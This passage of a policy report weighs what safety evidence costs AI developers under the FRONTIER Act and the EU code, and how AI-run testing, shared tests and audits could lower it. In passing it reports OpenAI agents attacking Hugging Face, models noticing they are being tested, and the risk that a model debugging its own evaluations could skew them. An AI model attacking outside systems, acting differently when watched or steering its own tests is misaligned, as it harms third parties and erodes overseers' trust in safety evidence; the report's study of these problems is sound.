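| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the same period | A government-licensed verifier that assesses whether safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months |

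For a company that only just qualifies as large, a $5 million audit programme would cost $15 million over the 36 months, which is 1.5% of its development spending but 30% of its revenue. A company that has raised $1 billion to develop AI can afford the audit despite its low revenue. For a company at the bottom of the top tier, the same programme would cost 0.15% of development spending and 0.3% of revenue. Even a programme like Anthropic's, at $200 million a year, would cost that company 6% of its development spending.

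A company must meet both financial tests to leave the bottom tier, so a lab with billions from investors but no sales would stay there. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes a gap in an earlier draft that would have let such a lab train frontier models without any obligations under it, and gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The new bill closes the gap only partly, since the lab would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents but wouldn't need an audit. The lighter requirements help newcomers, but they may be too lenient for one with a very capable model.

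The official in charge could also raise the tiers' thresholds for computing, revenue and spending over time, but not lower them. Raising them would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the official couldn't lower the computing threshold to cover those models. The Canary Institute wants to allow reductions instead of increases.

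### Open-weight developers

Safety evidence can cost more relative to revenue for developers who publish their models' weights, because many people use those models without paying. The evidence can also be harder to produce. A company that runs its own model can show that a filter blocks dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads published weights can remove the filter or retrain the model to ignore its safety training. A convincing test of a published model therefore has to include modified versions that a determined user might make.

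The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for developers who release their weights, because its security requirement applies only to weights that a developer keeps private. But releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. That seems reasonable, because release changes the risk and can't be undone, but it adds a cost that closed developers don't have.

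In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that frontier safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". He writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. A rule based on capability would not affect most of these models. But if it made the strongest open models rarer, downstream firms would depend more on a few closed suppliers, including OpenAI.

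### OpenAI's support for a federal audit requirement

On 15 September 2026, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI supported independent verification, which Lehane said "we can support", rather than the whole bill (Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026)). The House had referred the bill to two committees in July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

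The bill would give a verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover models that a company uses only internally. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking these rules at $1 million per violation per day. The Canary Institute estimates that only about five companies would need a verifier.

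A week earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress to impose mandatory national rules on it and its competitors, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lehane wrote that the rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups, and that a federal framework shouldn't entrench incumbents.

Critics doubt that large developers should have so much influence over their own regulation. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want those two companies to design it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares AI with the airlines, whose regulator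 approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

The airline comparison fits the FRONTIER Act poorly. The airlines' regulator could refuse to let a new company compete. Under the bill, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but it wouldn't need the government's approval to enter the market. The government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the government renewed it based on a new finding.

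Supporters emphasise how few companies the strictest rules would reach. One endorsement that Capitol Releases published says the bill focuses on the companies pushing the frontier and would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers without writing detailed technical standards into law. These arguments concern the bill's design and could be right even if OpenAI's motives were selfish.

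The theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't explain OpenAI's position well, because the most expensive requirement would fall on OpenAI and on competitors that can afford it just as easily. A company trying to burden start-ups would push for lower thresholds, and OpenAI has publicly asked for the opposite. Many start-ups would probably rather have no mandate at all. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and investors in San Francisco welcoming the White House's hands-off approach. Larger companies also disagree among themselves. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

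Replacing state laws is a more convincing commercial motive. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports replacing state frontier-safety laws once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Illinois already requires a yearly outside audit, so a single federal system could save OpenAI from proving similar things several times. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that a patchwork of state laws diverts resources from safety, especially at start-ups. But start-ups below the thresholds have few duties under these state laws, so the saving would go mainly to large developers.

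OpenAI also had reason to change its mind after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Lehane attributes the change to a jump in AI capabilities and argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. That explanation fits both concern about safety and commercial interest, and OpenAI's public statements can't show which mattered more.

The bill's deadlines could still favour established firms. The first very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licensed one with room for a client. The year would begin for all of them even if that verifier could take only one client. A company that became a very large developer later would have just 90 days. If every verifier were busy, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one, though a court might be lenient.

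More verifiers would make this less likely. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Government-run assessment could also guarantee a newcomer a place in the queue, if the government could hire enough experts.

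Established developers could gain a subtler advantage by shaping the standards. The bill requires safety frameworks to draw on widely accepted industry practices, which today are mostly those of the largest companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the leading companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. If verifiers judged everyone by those companies' methods, a newcomer with a different but equally safe approach would have to pay for extra evidence, while its established rivals could submit what they already had.

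## What could make good evidence cheaper

The FRONTIER Act would protect smaller firms by requiring less evidence from them. Other proposals are meant to make evidence cheaper by having AI produce it, sharing it between firms, or reusing it from one version of a product to the next. Regulators could also give more credit for results, so that firms benefit from an effective practice even if it is hard to document.

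### Compliance work that AI can do

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over a growing share of the compliance work that people do at a computer. This work includes running safety tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, following changes in the law, filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. They expect smaller savings where a rule calls for human testers or physical security. If a law made developers wait six months before publishing a model's weights, AI couldn't shorten the wait or make it cheaper.

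In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, makes the stronger prediction that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers can treat most rules as costless. Ohm argues that compliance is mostly routine legal work, which language models already do well, and that AI can at least partly automate every duty in the EU's AI Act. Cheap AI-based consultancies would let start-ups benefit as much as large firms.

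Ohm's definition of compliance costs covers paperwork and due diligence, but not the product changes that a rule requires. Much of the cost would therefore remain even if Ohm is right. In the CEPS study, making the documents free would cut the yearly cost of the five product requirements by only about a sixth. Ohm also makes exceptions for vague rules and for rules that require people to consult each other, such as those requiring review by a company's board. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does.

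Cheaper compliance may also lead regulators to demand more of it. Ohm describes a German copyright case about a rule that lets website owners forbid data mining if they do so in "machine-readable" form. Many people took this to mean a small standard file listing what automated programs may collect. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that ordinary terms of service could count too, because language models can now read them. Ohm uses the case as an example of what AI can automate, but it is also an example of how automation can expand a duty. If AI cut the cost of each document by 90% and regulators then asked for ten times as many, firms would save nothing.

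### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing an "automatability trigger" into some laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law that covers models that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen, and bans exporting their weights without permission. Testing whether a model does this now depends heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford.

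The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. All these figures are illustrative. The price cap would help small firms without exempting them. A company with $2 million in revenue would pay at most 0.5% of that to test one model.

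Proving that the test works could be the most expensive step. To show that it is highly reliable, an evaluator would need to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch them all. Building that collection would be risky. False alarms would add to the cost. If one model in 100 were dangerous, about half of the flagged models would be harmless, and experts would have to examine each of them. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

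The rule could also come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before a cheap test for them. O'Keefe and Frazier reply, in a shorter version of their argument for Lawfare (*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*), that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk. That is plausible for general abilities, but a model could be good at biology before anyone has validated a test of that ability. They also acknowledge that an official who opposed regulation could delay the finding for years. A fixed date after which the law applies anyway would limit both problems, but firms would lose the guarantee of low costs.

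### Savings from AI-run tests

Several tools already do part of this work. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, invents situations that might provoke it, runs them on a model and scores the results. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes safety tests combining images and text. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses simulated customers to test a chat product.

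| Work | With AI | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom: tests of four behaviours on 16 models | A few days | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues: a new safety benchmark | One week and $1.34 in model fees | Months |
| Simulated customers: 108 test conversations | 12 minutes and $0.17 | $1,080 for two testers (estimate) |

Bloom's tests produced 19,200 transcripts. Grading alone would cost $1.44 million if experts charged $150 an hour and spent half an hour on each transcript. The $1.34 for the image benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because about 45% of the roughly 300,000 images the system started from came from safety datasets that other people had already built.

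These tests are promising but uneven. Scores from Bloom's best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with human scores, though on only 40 transcripts. Bloom also distinguished nine out of ten deliberately altered models from their normal versions, and in the tenth case the normal version already behaved the same way. But the results depend on which AI runs the test. GPT-5 barely brought out one trait that Opus 4.1 found easily, so a developer could get a more favorable result by choosing a weaker tester. *ANCHOR* (2026) identifies a similar problem with AI auditors that refuse to play a malicious user, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

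Bloom measures behaviours that a researcher has already defined, and Gupta and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking whether code works or an answer is correct. Inventing a good test is harder to automate. AI models designed evaluations for METR, which considered none of them useful. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), an AI system built evaluations, 65% of which ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt, so people would still have to repair or reject about a third. The largest savings so far are therefore in testing ordinary products and familiar behaviours, which suits small downstream firms better than frontier developers.

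### When documents become too cheap

For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model write 120 extracts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Legal experts gave the extracts a median score of 4 out of 5 for plausibility.

A regulator learns little about a firm from a document that any firm could produce. Suppose 80% of firms are careful. If every careful firm can write a convincing document but only a quarter of careless firms can, a firm with a convincing document has a 94% chance of being careful. If AI lets every firm write one, the chance falls to 80%, the same as before the regulator read the document.

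AI can make reading cheaper too. On a five-point scale of compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median for all but seven of the 120 extracts, while o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the extracts. But both models were judging descriptions, and even a perfect reader can't tell from a description whether the firm built what it describes. Marino and Lane want software to check compliance continuously, but in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) they warn that such software will wrongly pass a system if nobody gives it the facts that show a violation. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for test results and logs that an auditor can trace back to the product.

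### AI checkers that share mistakes

Using a model to help produce evidence about itself can also make that evidence less trustworthy. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic didn't think this created a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

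Even two well-behaved models may overlook the same fault. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to almost 10%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that correlation between models of the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26, which in this example would still let about 8% of faults past both checkers. In the paper's own data, this pairing reduced the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the rate rose slightly.

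Paying for more checkers doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 judges provided about as much as 2.6 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may get worse.

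An AI judge may also favor related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. But in a test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge gained no advantage from being in the same family as the model that wrote the text.

Developers can measure the problem by having people check a sample of the AI's verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no human answers. They give models opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check can't detect a mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

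### Shared tests and publicly funded evaluators

Sharing works best for evidence with a high fixed cost. If five frontier developers shared the fifty expert-written tasks priced earlier at $750,000, each would pay $150,000, and their results would be easier to compare.

Developers already share some tools. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations. Anthropic says researchers can use it to test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

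Small firms may get more from simpler tools. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, developed with the Norwegian Directorate of Health, is a testing tool that can run on a firm's own computer with freely available models. SimpleAudit's developers report that Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the documents that the AI Act requires. Firms that use them don't have to work out what to write, but their staff still have to follow the procedures the templates describe.

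A shared test becomes less informative once developers train their models to pass it or the models learn to recognise it. Gupta and colleagues found that newer Claude models often noticed that they were being tested, and warn that this could get worse if Bloom's tests end up in training data. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder to recognise. An evaluator could also keep some tasks secret and replace any that leak. With both remedies, part of the cost of building a test recurs.

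Public money could pay for tests that no single firm wants to fund. FedRAMP's sponsors preferred to let another agency pay for the first review, and AI firms have the same reason to wait. A publicly funded evaluator would depend less on the companies it tests and could give start-ups the same service as large developers. But if the whole market relied on one flawed test, every product could have the same undetected fault. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest funding data and computing for compliance tools, or promising in advance to buy tools that work.

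### Passing evidence from supplier to customer

A model supplier can test its model once and give the results to thousands of customers. This helps small firms most, because they couldn't afford to repeat the tests. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to firms that build on the model (*AI Act Documents* lists the commitments).

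But the customer has to trust what it receives. According to Marino and Lane, checking a supplier's information without direct access to the underlying data or model is an open problem. A signed record of the exact model version, test and score would at least make it harder for a supplier to present old results as new. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that would apply to only one release, and a firm that retrained the model would have to update the card with new evaluations.

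### Reusing evidence after an update

The EU's code allows a broader kind of reuse. Signatories can skip an independent outside evaluation if they show that a new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. At The Future Society's prices, this would save a developer of a 10²⁶ model about €216,000 and up to three months. The comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, so it could miss a dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't cover. Signatories can also claim an exemption if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator, which could happen often while evaluators are scarce.

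Old results are least reliable after retraining. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a small Llama model that researchers had deliberately made fragile. Its safety scores fell sharply after a single training step on harmless data and were still low after hundreds. The experiment shows that good results before an update can't guarantee safety after it. It doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that retraining a model for one task can change which unrelated requests it refuses.

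Changes to an AI agent's stored memories, tools or working procedures can alter its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing the complete system that users will get. For the firm selling hiring software, this suggests a rough division between the test results it can keep and the tests it should repeat.

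| What changed | Evidence the firm can keep | What it should test again |
|---|---|---|
| The screen that recruiters see | Tests of how the product ranks applicants | Whether recruiters notice and correct mistakes |
| The instructions or tools, but not the model | The supplier's tests of the model | The whole product |
| The firm retrained the model | Test designs and human judgements | The whole product, including behaviour the firm didn't mean to change |
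| The supplier replaced the model | Test designs and human judgements | The whole product, plus any new abilities |

The full retests in the last two rows needn't be expensive. The firm can repeat its fairness test for about $48 by reusing the recruiter's judgements. Some device makers similarly repeat an agreed test under the FDA's change plans. Reuse saves far less in trials with human participants, because people have to use the new model for the result to be meaningful.

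### Giving credit for more than documents

Rules that reward companies for producing documents can undo some of these gains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the EU's code comply with the AI Act, which reduces those companies' administrative burden. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest going further. Under their proposal, firms that properly use an approved AI compliance tool might face fewer inspections, or a law might treat such use as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence lawsuits.

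That certainty would be valuable to a small firm with no legal department. But if a tool checks only what is easy to document and using it rules out negligence claims, the firm has less reason to do anything the tool doesn't check. The firm would have more reason to do so if using the tool created only a presumption that a regulator or victim could challenge. O'Keefe and Frazier would also deny protection to firms that mislead the tool.

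Audit rights cost little until someone uses them. At BSI's price of €2,390 a day, a five-day audit costs about €12,000. If a regulator audited one firm in 20 each year, the average cost would be about €600 a firm, compared with the €9,000 budgeted for a yearly audit in the CEPS study. The regulator should pay, because otherwise the few small firms it selects would bear the whole cost. In Burnat and Davidson's model, strong enough independent audits eliminate the harm on their own.

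Rare audits, however, need large penalties to deter neglect. If neglecting its monitoring saves a firm €30,000 a year, a one-in-20 chance of discovery deters it only if the penalty is above €600,000, which could bankrupt a small firm. Auditing one firm in four would lower the required penalty to €120,000 but raise the average audit cost per firm to about €3,000. More frequent audits with smaller penalties are therefore likely to suit small firms better.

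Incident reporting is also cheap for a firm that has few incidents. The EU's code requires companies to report serious incidents quickly, and within two days if they affect critical infrastructure (*Overview of the Code of Practice*). But judging developers by their number of reports can make those that monitor well look worse. If two developers each have ten incidents, and the first detects nine while the second detects only one, the second looks nine times as safe. Regulators can avoid this by penalising firms for hiding incidents or failing to look for them, and by letting auditors search a sample of logs for unreported incidents.

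Liability can reward effective practices that are hard to document. It also spares a small firm most of the paperwork before it sells anything, though an insurer may ask for similar evidence before covering the firm. But O'Keefe and Frazier cite Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on experience with cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance won't be enough.

Courts could make these claims cheaper to prove by requiring developers to keep logs and hand them over after an accident. If a court could treat missing logs as a sign of fault, a developer would gain little by not keeping them. This could work well for hiring software, because its maker can compensate a rejected applicant. It would work badly for a catastrophe that the developer couldn't pay for, so regulators would still need evidence before the harm happens.
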